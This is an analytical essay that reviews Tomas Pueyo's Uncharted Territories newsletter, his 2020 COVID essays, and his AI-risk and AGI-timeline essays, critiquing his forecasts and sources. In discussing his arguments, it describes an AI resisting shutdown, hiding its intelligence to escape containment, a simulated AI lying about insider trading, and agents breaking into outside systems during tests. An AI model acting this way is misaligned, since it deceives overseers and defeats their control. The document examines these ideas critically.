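# Uncharted Territories, Tomas Pueyo's newsletter, and its essays on AI risk and the singularity

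## The author, the newsletter and its readers

Uncharted Territories is an email newsletter that Tomas Pueyo has published on Substack since 2021. It covers history, geography, energy, fertility and space. Since 2023 Pueyo has also argued in it that artificial intelligence may soon exceed human intelligence, could kill us, and will remake the economy. He is an engineer by training and a former technology executive, not an AI researcher. He writes about AI much as he wrote about epidemics in 2020, as an outsider who reads the specialists, does his own calculations with their numbers, and shares his conclusions with a very large audience.

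Pueyo has two master's degrees in engineering, from École Centrale Paris and ICAI in Madrid, and an MBA from Stanford. He worked as a consultant, as he mentions in *The Dawn of Magic* (2026), and then spent more than a decade building products at Silicon Valley companies. When the pandemic began, he was vice president of growth at Course Hero, a site where students share study notes. Growth executives work to make user numbers compound. In an interview for Stanford GSB's *Tomás Pueyo, MBA ’10 on His Viral Post* (2020), he said, "I think it's human not to understand exponential growth," and called his background in growth "a critical factor" in his reading of the early case counts from China.

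### The essays of March 2020

On 10 March 2020 Pueyo posted *Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now* (2020) on the blogging site Medium. The essay distinguishes official cases, which authorities learn of when a patient is diagnosed, from true cases, which include everyone who has the virus. In Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, health officials later worked out how many true cases there had been by asking patients when their symptoms had started. The official count up to 22 January was 444, while the reconstructed count was about 12,000. Pueyo argued that Western governments were looking at official cases when they should have been acting on true cases.

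Pueyo estimated true cases by working backwards from deaths. Deaths from the virus came about 17 days after infection, on average. If 1% of infected people die, one death today implies about 100 infections 17 days ago. He assumed that cases doubled every 6.2 days, so those 100 would have grown about eightfold, to around 800 (the exact factor is nearer seven). Washington State had 22 deaths and 140 official cases, and the method gave roughly 16,000 true cases. But 19 of the deaths came from a single cluster. Counting that cluster as one death lowered the estimate to 3,000, and a separate estimate by Trevor Bedford, who studied mutations in the virus, was about 1,100. Pueyo published all three estimates and concluded only that the true number was in the thousands. The estimates vary widely, but even the lowest was about eight times the official count, which was enough to support his argument.

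The essay's best-known claim is that locking down one day later produced 40% more cases in a model with invented numbers, chosen to look roughly like Hubei's. Pueyo told politicians and business leaders to send people home at once, and wrote that the entire world would be in lockdown within two to four weeks.

*Coronavirus: The Hammer and the Dance* (2020) followed nine days later and compared three policies for what to do next. If the United States did nothing, about 75% of people would catch the virus, hospitals would collapse, and 4% of the infected, about 10 million people, would die. Pueyo got 500,000 deaths with gentler assumptions, and he expected the true figure to fall somewhere in between. Mitigation, or milder measures that slow the epidemic without stopping it, would still overwhelm intensive care. He favoured suppression, in two phases. The "Hammer" is a hard lockdown that pushes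 R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, far below 1, so that the outbreak shrinks fast. The "Dance" is the longer period until a vaccine arrives, in which governments keep R just under 1 with cheaper tools such as testing, contact tracing, isolation and masks, and tighten the rules only when cases rise.

Modellers at Imperial College London had projected a suppression phase of about five months, followed by another large peak. Pueyo argued that the Hammer would take "weeks, not months" and that a big peak need not follow. He cited Hubei, which had its outbreak under control in about five weeks, and South Korea, which had managed without ordering people to stay home. His simulation of suppression in the United States, which cut R to 0.62, ended with about 3,000 deaths, and a variant in which R fell only to 0.98 ended with 15,000. He gave the fatality rate in that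 simulation inconsistently, as 0.6% in a caption and 0.9% in the text below it. Nobody had yet collected data on each measure's cost and its effect on R, so the chart meant to help politicians weigh the two used invented figures, which he labelled as such.

The readership was enormous, though nearly every figure for it comes from Pueyo. BuzzFeed News' *I'm Not An Epidemiologist But…* reported 37 million views for the first essay, "according to" him, and found that a content marketing firm was promoting it to journalists. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Radio Corona* (2020), he put the figure at more than 40 million. He later gave 20 million for the second essay. His terms also spread to policy writing. For instance, *Coronavirus*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, borrowed "hammer" and "dance" to describe the phases of the crisis.

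### What the specialists said, and what happened

Specialists disagreed about Pueyo, though some health experts praised the first essay. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News that most of what circulated online was "garbage", but that social media, not the federal government, had taught Americans to keep apart. Pueyo defended his method on the grounds of speed, saying, "You make decisions first and then you correct later."

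On 12 March 2020 Channel 4 News in Britain interviewed Pueyo alongside John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the British government. While Edmunds talked about herd immunity, Pueyo shook his head and covered his face with his hands. A columnist in the New Statesman had found Pueyo's essay "too strident to be credible", especially from a man with no visible scientific qualifications. In *What does Covid-19 mean for expertise?*, Warren Pearce of the University of Sheffield judged that the "broad tenor" of Pueyo's case had proved right, since government advisers were by then saying that delay had caused many deaths. Pearce also complained that Pueyo had not published his methods, which is a little unfair because the essay links to a spreadsheet that readers could copy and alter.

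Later evidence mostly supports Pueyo's call for haste. David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, thought that locking down about three days sooner could have halved the death rate, according to Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll*. Lady Hallett, who chaired the UK's Covid inquiry, concluded that by the time ministers first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one. Mark Honigsbaum, who quotes Hallett in *Lockdown Redux*, accepts that this was true by the third week of March 2020, but holds that lockdown did considerable damage to the economy and to mental health, whereas Pueyo had promised a "reasonable cost".

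The 40% figure is less well supported. Growth of 40% a day means a doubling every two days, but elsewhere in the essay Pueyo used a doubling time of 6.2 days, which is about 12% a day. Graham Medley, another government adviser, told Prospect that British cases had doubled between 19 and 23 March, or about 19% a day. So a day's delay was harmful, but probably about half as harmful as the essay's most quoted number implied.

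"Weeks, not months" was wrong for most of the West. England's first lockdown began on 23 March 2020, non-essential shops stayed shut until mid-June, and further national lockdowns followed in November and January. Science-Based Medicine's *10000 deaths* notes that about 0.3% of Americans had died of COVID two years on, which is roughly a million people. That is near the bottom of Pueyo's range for doing nothing, but the United States did act, so the toll is weak evidence about whether the range was right. It is also more than 300 times the toll in his main suppression scenario.

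In his defence, the forecast was conditional. The subtitle referred to what the next 18 months could look like "if Leaders Buy Us Time", and most Western governments never built the testing and tracing that the Dance depended on. A later article, *The Top 25 Mistakes of COVID Mismanagement*, suggests that Pueyo also blamed execution. But he had also written that Western countries could "definitely" control their outbreaks within weeks, with little evidence beyond the East Asian examples. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *The Hammer and the Dance* noted at the time that, after a strong opening, the Dance was "only motivated by analogy and rhetoric", with no numbers for a Western country. Readers of the AI essays might keep in mind that Pueyo saw early where the pandemic was heading, when many officials did not, but was too sure about how large the effects would be and how long they would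 last.

### The newsletter

Substack approached Pueyo after the COVID essays and offered to support a newsletter. He launched it in 2021 with *Enter the Uncharted Territories of the 21st Century*, a post built around a list of beliefs: that some people alive today will live forever, that nation-states will gradually become irrelevant, that Bitcoin will replace gold, and that AI will make lives "unrecognizably better" but also push many people into poverty. He already had an unfinished book on automation, AI and inequality.

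Most weeks subscribers get one free article and one premium article on a related theme. The premium article may go deeper or present what Pueyo called his "edgiest, more radical, and more exploratory ideas". Paying readers also get the archive and a say in which topics come next. This pattern has continued, and the free post of 4 December 2026 opens with a reference to that week's premium one. Part of the argument in the AI essays is therefore behind the paywall, where fewer critics will see it.

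Much of the rest is about history and geography. Pueyo's list of recommended articles includes pieces on why Europeans colonised America before Africa, the shape of cities, remote work and how to give feedback. AI became a higher priority in February 2023, when he surveyed readers and reported the answers in *Results of the Survey on How to Improve Uncharted Territories* (2023). Generative AI, which produces text and images, was their top interest, and he promised to spend "substantially more time on it". His AI posts tend to come in bursts. Of the twelve most recent on the newsletter's AI page, which run from 11 November 2025 to 30 July 2026, five appeared in November 2025. Those twelve would be about a sixth of his output for the period at two articles a week, or closer to a quarter at the slower pace implied by the 345 issues listed in the directory Reletter. Both figures are rough because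 he files some AI pieces under other headings.

Readers seem to respond to AI when Pueyo makes his largest claims about it. On an index page of twelve posts covering what he calls "Future History", the January 2025 essay *The Most Important Time in History Is Now* has 466 likes. The next most liked post, on peak oil, has 250.

Pueyo said at the newsletter's launch in 2021 that "tens of thousands" of people were on his email list. The guest notes for an undated podcast, PolicyViz's *Episode 247 Tomas Pueyo*, list 75,000 readers and 300,000 Twitter followers. In June 2026 the newsletter's home page advertised "over 111,000 subscribers". The first and last figures are Pueyo's own, and the podcast's probably came from him too. Reletter, which is independent of him, gives no subscriber count. The totals don't separate paying readers from free ones, so they are little help in estimating his income.

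Some of the AI essays have reached people who never subscribed. BlueDot Impact recorded *The Most Important Time in History Is Now* for the podcast that accompanies its AI Safety Fundamentals courses. A place in a course is decent evidence that teachers in the field find an essay clear and useful to beginners, but weaker evidence that they accept its forecasts. 3 Quarks Daily, a website that gathers essays from around the web, has also reprinted Pueyo's work.

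### How Pueyo researches his articles

In 2020, Pueyo told BuzzFeed News that he had aggregated the opinions of experts, and he credited *The Hammer and the Dance* to volunteers working around the clock, including an epidemiologist. By November 2026, his main research tool was ChatGPT, as he explained in *How I Use AI* (2026). He pays $200 a month for it and has about a dozen conversations with it a day.

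Pueyo recommends the habits he follows when using AI. He sets the model's thinking effort to suit the question, because the instant setting fails on anything niche or recent, while the slowest checks many sources and challenges its own reasoning before answering. He writes prompts that can run longer than other people's articles, and sometimes asks the model to write the prompt for him. He keeps all the conversations for each piece of work in a shared project, because otherwise the model loses the context and "will invent things". He also hands over whole tasks, which recently included gathering municipal data for a map of Brazil, building a database for an article on military history, listing potential sponsors, and investigating the 30 jobs most likely to disappear because of AI. In one case he asked for a lot of data with which to "create a thesis" on the origin of Europe's topography.

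That last request goes beyond looking up facts. If a model selects the data on which Pueyo builds a thesis, its mistakes and slant can affect the essay before he starts writing, and they will be harder to spot than a wrong date. The list of threatened jobs raises another problem, because an AI product is helping to assess what AI will do. This does not by itself make the essays unreliable. Many researchers now work this way, and a model that draws on many sources may well catch errors that a lone writer would miss. But readers who want to rely on a number in a recent essay should check the linked source. The article describes his practice in late 2026, and he may have worked differently on the essays of 2023.

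### Terms in the AI essays

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans can do. Definitions vary a good deal, and a forecast of AGI by a certain year means little until one knows which definition the forecaster had in mind. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Pueyo often calls it "God", as in the title of his November 2025 essay *When Will We Make God?*

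The singularity is a point at which AI drives change too fast to predict or follow. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The fear that AI could kill us is largely a fear that people will build superintelligence before they know how to align it.

Pueyo relies heavily on Metaculus for dates. The website pools many people's probability forecasts on questions such as when the first AGI will appear. He calls its results "the market", although nobody trades money there.

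## The first warnings about AI, 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Pueyo published *OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity*, using the firing to introduce an argument that AI could kill everyone. The argument was already familiar in AI safety circles, mainly from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pueyo published a second essay, *The Singularity Is Fear*, on 23 November, after Altman had got his job back.

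### From self-improvement to extinction

Pueyo defined AGI as a machine that can do nearly anything a human can, whether mental or, through robots, physical. He included "deciding what it wants to do", so an AGI by his definition must set its own goals. A system that could do all human mental work, but only when asked, would not qualify, and much of his argument would not apply to it. Pueyo assumed that the first AGI would set its own goals.

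Humans can do computer engineering, so an AGI could too, and it could work on improving itself. It would not need sleep, and it could run 50 copies of itself that exchange data thousands of times faster than people talk. This follows fairly directly from the definition of AGI. Pueyo then made the much bigger claim that each improvement would make the system better at finding the next, until "within a few cycles" it had "the intelligence of a God". He calls this runaway process FOOM.

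Here he assumed that improvements would not get harder to find once the easy ones ran out, and that shortages of chips or electricity would not slow the process. He argued that a superintelligent AGI could overcome such shortages by making a fortune on the stock market and inventing nanorobots to build whatever it needed. But this argument presupposes the superintelligence that the process is supposed to produce.

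Pueyo offered two precedents from Google's AI lab DeepMind. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and another system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a problem on which he said humans had made no progress in 50 years. These examples show that machines can overtake people quickly in a narrow field, but neither system redesigned itself. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play and score millions of games quickly, whereas AI research needs slow and expensive experiments.

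Pueyo feared that an AI with a human-level ability to improve itself would become superintelligent in "hours, days, or weeks". Forecasters on Metaculus expected the step from weak AI to superintelligence to take nearly two years. Pueyo discounted their estimate because weak AI generally means human-level skill at one narrow task. But Metaculus defines weak AGI as a single system that passes a Turing test, a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and does well at an Atari game, so he probably had less reason to discount the forecast than he thought.

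Others who take the risk seriously have been more cautious about how fast AI will advance. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *My AI Opinions* that AI took a few years to go from first beating professionals at chess and Go to beating all humans. He says the gap could be shorter for general intelligence because of self-improvement, or longer because of compute shortages. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

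To explain why such a machine might harm us, Pueyo used Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Humans might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paper clips. An AI with almost any other goal would have the same reasons to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is the best-argued part of the essay. It assumes that the AI pursues its goal without limit and that great intelligence is compatible with such a foolish goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his review of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, was unsure whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

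Pueyo also worried that an AGI might rewrite its own goals. This fits badly with the paper clip story, because a system whose goal is to make paper clips has a strong reason to keep that goal. He dropped the idea in a later comment, writing that the danger was an AI "running with the ones we give it".

Pueyo based his case that alignment is "impossible so far" mostly on human disagreement. People have fought wars and argued about morality for thousands of years, so he doubted they could tell a machine what they want. This implies that the machine's makers would have to settle ethics first, but people don't need to agree on every moral question to want an AI that refrains from killing them. Pueyo said little about the harder problem of getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal reliably. He added that we must succeed on the first attempt, because the first superintelligence is likely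 to be the last. That depends on FOOM, since researchers could learn from the mistakes of weaker systems if improvement took years.

Nor, he thought, could anyone contain an AGI. It would hide its intelligence until it was too strong to stop. As evidence that AIs deceive, he cited an experiment in which a simulated AI committed insider trading and lied about it, which is relevant, and chatbots' "hallucinations", which are mostly errors and show little about intent. Cutting the internet connection would not be enough, since researchers had shown that malware can send data through the vibrations of a computer's fan. And people would still have to talk to the AGI. Pueyo wrote that in experiments, humans playing an AGI had "consistently" persuaded their gatekeepers to release them, but he gave no count of the trials. (In 2026 some AI agents did break into outside systems during tests, without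 needing any such tricks.)

Pueyo argues that even a well-aligned AGI would not end the danger, because somebody else could build a bad one. The good AGI would have to take over enough of the world to prevent that, perhaps by sending nanobots to burn all AI chips.

He ended by putting the chance that AGI would be good for humanity at "maybe 70-80%", which left a 20–30% chance of destruction. He wanted AI to move as fast as possible, but asked whether even a 1% risk was worth taking, and thought waiting years or decades for a safe AGI would be justified.

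### Why the board fired Altman

OpenAI's structure made it reasonable to suspect a safety dispute. A charity controlled the company, and the charity's board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Pueyo argued that OpenAI's founders had chosen this structure so that directors with no financial stake could fire a chief executive who neglected safety.

Pueyo's evidence about Altman was circumstantial. Some employees had left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI cared too little about alignment, and Elon Musk, an early funder, thought it was moving too fast. Pueyo worked out that four of the six directors must have voted for the firing, since neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, would have. The four included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was known for his concern about alignment, and Helen Toner, who had made her career in the field. Pueyo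 also wrote that Sutskever had built a new alignment team "just after the ousting". This seems to be wrong, because OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July, according to a passage he quoted in his second essay.

At this stage Pueyo called his explanation a guess. He also wrote that the worst outcome, Altman at Microsoft with unlimited money and computing power, was "exactly what happened", but Altman was back at OpenAI within days.

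In the second essay, Pueyo turned his guess into a conclusion, writing that "This drama is about AI safety". One of his two main sources was Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), in which two unnamed people described a letter from staff researchers about a discovery that could threaten humanity. OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. But the letter was one factor in a longer list of grievances, and Reuters had been unable to review a copy, a caveat missing from the passage Pueyo quoted.

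The other source was Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He described a safety-testing group of about 30 people, only half of them engaged, and a director who had not tried the model. OpenAI removed him from the group after he spoke to that director. His account is good evidence that the board was poorly informed, but much weaker evidence of why it acted a year later. Labenz wrote that he would trust Altman "more than most" to make the right decisions about AI.

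Pueyo promised to read the report of the investigation that OpenAI's interim chief executive had announced. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust between them. The firm found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or about the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as Fortune (2024) reported. This is strong evidence against Pueyo's version, though OpenAI had an interest in the result and released only the summary.

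Toner had no such interest, and she too rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. In May 2024 she told a podcast that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, according to Fortune (2024). The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Gizmodo quoted her as saying that all four directors who fired him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Her account confirms Pueyo's count of the votes and his other conclusion in the second essay, that Altman's behaviour worried the board.

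Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. A board that exists to keep AGI safe can hardly do so if it can't trust the chief executive. So a weak version of Pueyo's claim, that distrust mattered partly because of the board's mission, has some merit. There is very little support for the stronger version, that the directors feared OpenAI was approaching an AGI it could not contain.

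### Objections from readers

The best-informed objection in the comments came from a lecturer who taught a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford. He was almost certainly Jerry Kaplan, since Pueyo addressed him as Jerry and he listed two of Kaplan's books, *Humans Need Not Apply* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, as his own. He called Pueyo's analysis of automation "hands down the best I've ever seen" and was assigning it to his students, but he thought the fear of FOOM was "way overblown".

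Kaplan argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise forever, and that self-improvement should level off. In his view, AI is a tool with the goals people give it. He thought wiping out humanity would take something like a Manhattan Project, and that we would have plenty of warning. He attributed the upheaval at OpenAI to bad corporate governance and inexperienced directors. The later accounts were closer to this explanation than to Pueyo's theory.

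Pueyo replied that OpenAI, with about 750 talented people, was itself a kind of Manhattan Project. He argued that evolution had improved brains slowly, through random variation and under pressure to reproduce, and that an artificial brain would have no such constraints. This explains why AI could improve faster than brains did, but it doesn't answer Kaplan's point about levelling off. Pueyo said he had thought of dozens of objections to the doom scenario but found that Yudkowsky had a response to each. Kaplan then conceded that the risk was above zero, but called it very low and pointed out that companies already train their models on human feedback about how to behave. Pueyo conceded in turn that AGI was not imminent and that the problem did not call for "crazy urgency like with COVID", although his essay had described the threat as rushing at us like a train.

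Another reader said the argument was untestable. Pueyo answered that anyone who could not show that the risk was below 1% over ten years "should be freaking out". The reader replied that people who expect AGI soon should have to prove it. Pueyo partly agreed. He accepted that they bear the burden of proof on timing, but said that anyone who calls AGI safe has to prove that too. This is fair, but it means he needs better evidence for his dates than an average of other people's guesses.

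In a separate exchange, a critic complained that Pueyo was treating AI as if it were human, and attributed Yudkowsky's views to a fearful personality and a death in his family. The critic thought an AGI would have no more reason to harm us than we have to harm squirrels, and that the fear of being supplanted as we supplanted the Neanderthals came from human evolution, which AI does not share. Pueyo replied that he used human language only to communicate, and asked to debate Yudkowsky's ideas instead of his psychology. The squirrel comparison worried him, because at best an AGI would leave us alone until we got in its way, and at worst it would wipe us out without hating us, as we do to many species. He added that Neanderthals may have died out because of competition, without fear or malice. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must be malevolent to be dangerous.

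A third participant objected that an AGI would have nowhere to hide, since no network of hijacked computers could run it, and that Pueyo was blurring AGI with superintelligence. Pueyo did not answer the point about hardware. He admitted the blurring and said he did it to keep his articles accessible. This is a serious weakness, because how a machine gets from human-level to godlike ability is one of the main things in dispute.

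### "What Would You Do If You Had 8 Years Left to Live?"

Pueyo returned to the subject in mid-2024 with *What Would You Do If You Had 8 Years Left to Live?* The title referred to 2032, the date Metaculus then gave for AGI, though its estimate has since moved. That date was at the early end of the 9 to 17 years he had reported in November 2023. He discussed what AGI would require, including investment, better algorithms, data and computing power. Training text might run short, but he reasoned that machines could learn well without reading the whole internet, since humans do. One reader objected that humans also learn from their senses. Another noticed that energy was missing from the list, and Pueyo agreed that he should look into it.

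The title claims more than the forecast supports. The forecast gives a date for AGI, which would also be the date of everyone's death only if AGI quickly became superintelligent, was misaligned and escaped control.

A reader who had admired the COVID essays told Pueyo that he was "drifting into the hype/doom side" of the debate, and recommended Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods. The reader thought that AI companies talked up extinction to distract regulators from their use of other people's work as training data, and that their models had largely stalled. Later progress proved the reader wrong about the stall. Pueyo replied that he could find no systematic rebuttal of the case for doom, and that Marcus had been consistently wrong about AI. He wrote that "All my reasoning points towards a >50% p(doom)", meaning the probability he puts on an AI catastrophe. But he believed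 the actual figure was much lower, and allowed that this might be motivated reasoning.

A person can consistently hold both views, because an argument may look sound and still contain a mistake. Suppose the chance of doom is 60% if Pueyo's reasoning is right and 5% if it is wrong. His 20% estimate to Kaplan would then mean he thought his reasoning had about a 27% chance of being right (0.27 × 60% + 0.73 × 5% ≈ 20%). The inputs are only illustrative, but they imply a lot of doubt for someone who had told Kaplan that he could follow every step and find no holes.

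Pueyo's discount is easier to defend than his reasons for it. He told Kaplan that he lowered the odds "inductively, based on previous cases, and through hope". Only the previous cases are evidence, since most predictions of the end of the world have failed. But when a critic used the same evidence, Pueyo replied that it was a mistake to call this risk overblown just because so many others had been. He can't consistently reject that argument and also use past false alarms to lower his own estimate.

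He could have given a better reason, which is that his argument needs five things to be true together: that AI can improve itself, that the process runs away, that the result has dangerous goals, that nobody can align it in time and that nobody can contain it. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. He could therefore find no flaw in any single step and still put the total well below 50%.

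*Varieties of Doom*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the term p(doom) for combining several different ideas. Pueyo is clearer than most because he reserves "existential" for threats that could wipe out humanity, and he does not count climate change or nuclear war among them. However, he did not say by when extinction might happen. This omission may not matter much for policy, since he considers even a 1% risk of extinction unacceptable.

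One of Pueyo's friends had chosen to take methamphetamine, no longer worried about the long-term consequences. When a reader called this an excuse, Pueyo defended the friend as "hyperrational". But by the odds Pueyo had published about eight months earlier, the friend would probably survive AGI and have to live with those consequences.

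## Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, 2025

In January 2025, Pueyo turned from whether AI would be dangerous to how soon it would arrive. In *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, he wrote that AI could be more intelligent than humans in one to five years, and godlike soon after. He was impressed that OpenAI had recently announced o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering, and that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had released a rival, R1, at a fraction of the usual price.

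### The o1 and o3 scores

The public could already use o3's predecessor, o1. It scored 120 on a Mensa IQ test, higher than about nine people in ten, and 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier ChatGPT model had scored 13% on that exam.

Pueyo relied on the scores OpenAI had announced for o3. On GPQA, a set of science questions that people can't answer by searching the web, o3 got 88%, while PhDs get about 81% in their own specialty. It solved 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished problems of which no earlier AI had solved more than 2%. It got 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The average person gets 75%.

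The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, measured a score of about 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, measured 41% at the model's low setting and 53% at its medium one. OpenAI's earlier, higher scores came from a different model, and the top ARC-AGI score took about 172 times as much computing as a score of 75.7%. Pueyo's figures described a system that hardly anyone could have afforded to run, though OpenAI's public models had passed both scores by the end of the year.

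His conclusion from the scores is harder to defend. He wrote that o3 was better than experts in their own fields, but GPQA is a multiple-choice exam. He also quoted OpenAI's head of product as saying that AI had become the 175th best coder in the world, and inferred from this that it could "code AI better than most humans". That ranking comes from programming contests, which use short, automatically scored puzzles. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six much stronger models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

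AI did reach one of the essay's milestones on time. Pueyo had written that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, would raise his odds of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won Olympiad gold by 2025. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

### What might slow AI down

Pueyo first dismissed the idea that the technology has a built-in limit. He quoted Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, who said his team had proved that transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, can solve any problem if allowed to write out enough intermediate steps. A proof like this shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that anyone could afford to run all the steps.

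Of the raw materials AI needed, Pueyo thought money would be no problem, since the whole world wanted to invest. US data centres would need about 200 terawatt-hours of extra electricity by 2028, and he wrote that wind and solar were adding about that much every year. Data centres would have to share the new power with other users and would also need it at night, but his estimate left a wide margin, and he mentioned batteries and fossil fuels in a footnote.

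He expected chips to be the tightest limit and took comfort in the number of firms competing with Nvidia. But most of those firms only design chips and pay the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them, so new competitors add less capacity than one might think.

Pueyo agreed that the labs had used up nearly all the data on the internet. He repeated his point from 2024 that humans learn from far less, and added that in many fields a computer can set a problem, let an AI attempt it, check the result and train the AI on the outcome. Labs trained the reasoning models in much this way, and it worked. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated around the time those models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Pueyo did not discuss that limit, which became important in 2026.

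DeepSeek seemed to ease every constraint at once, because R1 cost about 25 times less than o1. Pueyo wrote that DeepSeek had "just proved" that models could use orders of magnitude less money, energy and computing, though he acknowledged in a footnote that the company might be hiding how much computing it had used. He was wrong that R1 needed no human feedback. DeepSeek had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without human examples, but R1's training began with a curated set of examples. His own trial of R1 also swayed him. He had long wondered why a certain country was so populous, and R1 came up with the same hypotheses he had. This was a weak test, since his hypotheses may have been wrong.

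In the comments, a reader from the energy industry called it "glib" to assume a straight line from chatbots to AGI, and asked for a better argument. Pueyo replied that he was not trying to convince the reader and that time would tell. He made a fuller case ten months later.

### AGI as an automated AI researcher

In *When Will We Make God?*, Pueyo began with a standard definition of AGI as an AI that can do nearly all virtual tasks better than nearly any human. He then proposed a definition he considered more practical, an AI good enough to replace AI researchers. Unlike his 2023 definition, this one does not require the AI to do physical work or set its own goals.

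Pueyo took the reasoning from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, run experiments, interpret the results and repeat, all on a computer. The labs understand this job better than any other and have the strongest incentive to automate it. Once they do, AI improves faster and can take over other work, so Pueyo thought the labs saw "a straight shot" from there to superintelligence.

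The new definition makes the forecast easier to check, but it also moves the date of AGI earlier without any change in the technology. An AI could replace researchers years before it could replace janitors, whose work Pueyo considered extremely hard to automate. Dates based on the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

### From prediction error to research ability

Pueyo's first piece of evidence was a graph of "test loss", which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word in text it has never seen. The graph comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. For models of the best size for their computing budget, they found roughly

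L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the computing used in training and C₀ a constant. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data. Pueyo wrote that predictions get "linearly better" with each order of magnitude, but this is true only on a graph with logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so it cuts 11% from an ever smaller total. Over the seven orders of magnitude he mentions, the loss falls by about 55%.

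He concluded that with more resources the models would "eventually get there". The formula doesn't support this conclusion, because it contains no level of loss at which a model becomes able to do research. Loss is an average over all words, most of which are easy to guess, so a small fall in the average may hide a large gain in reasoning or almost none. One reader objected that the curve also requires ever more data, which was running out. In addition, much of the reasoning models' improvement came from practice on checkable problems, which the 2020 graph does not cover. The graph gave labs a good reason to keep spending, but a forecast date needs other evidence.

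### Longer tasks

Pueyo had good reason to care about AIs' time horizon, which the evaluator METR estimates by giving them software tasks that skilled people have also done. In tests of AI research skills, older models had beaten human researchers when both had up to two to four hours, but with more time, people did far better than the models.

METR (2026) originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. By August 2025, they were doubling about every 135 days, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

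Some of Pueyo's readers had complained that success half the time is useless and that the discussion should wait until AI reached 99%. He replied that progress at 50%, 80% and 90% is "basically the same", because AIs fail at long tasks when small mistakes pile up. If an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of h per hour, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−ht). The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / h and the 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / h, so the 80% horizon is always about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and when one doubles, the other does too.

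Actual models are less reliable than this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. METR's early estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, a ratio of 0.07, although the 14.5-hour figure is very uncertain.

OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of agents provide another test. In October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With a constant error rate they should have completed about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46²), but they completed 35%. So length matters less than Pueyo's model implies, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much that an agent can nearly always do some and almost never do others. Accumulating errors explain part of the drop in success on longer tasks, but the readers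 who asked about 99% had a stronger point than Pueyo acknowledged.

Naam (2026) makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from real work inside OpenAI. This probably overstates the gap, because no AI can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the jobs people hand over are impossible for anyone. But the comparison is a useful warning against reading benchmark hours as hours of office work.

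### Extending the trend to three weeks of work

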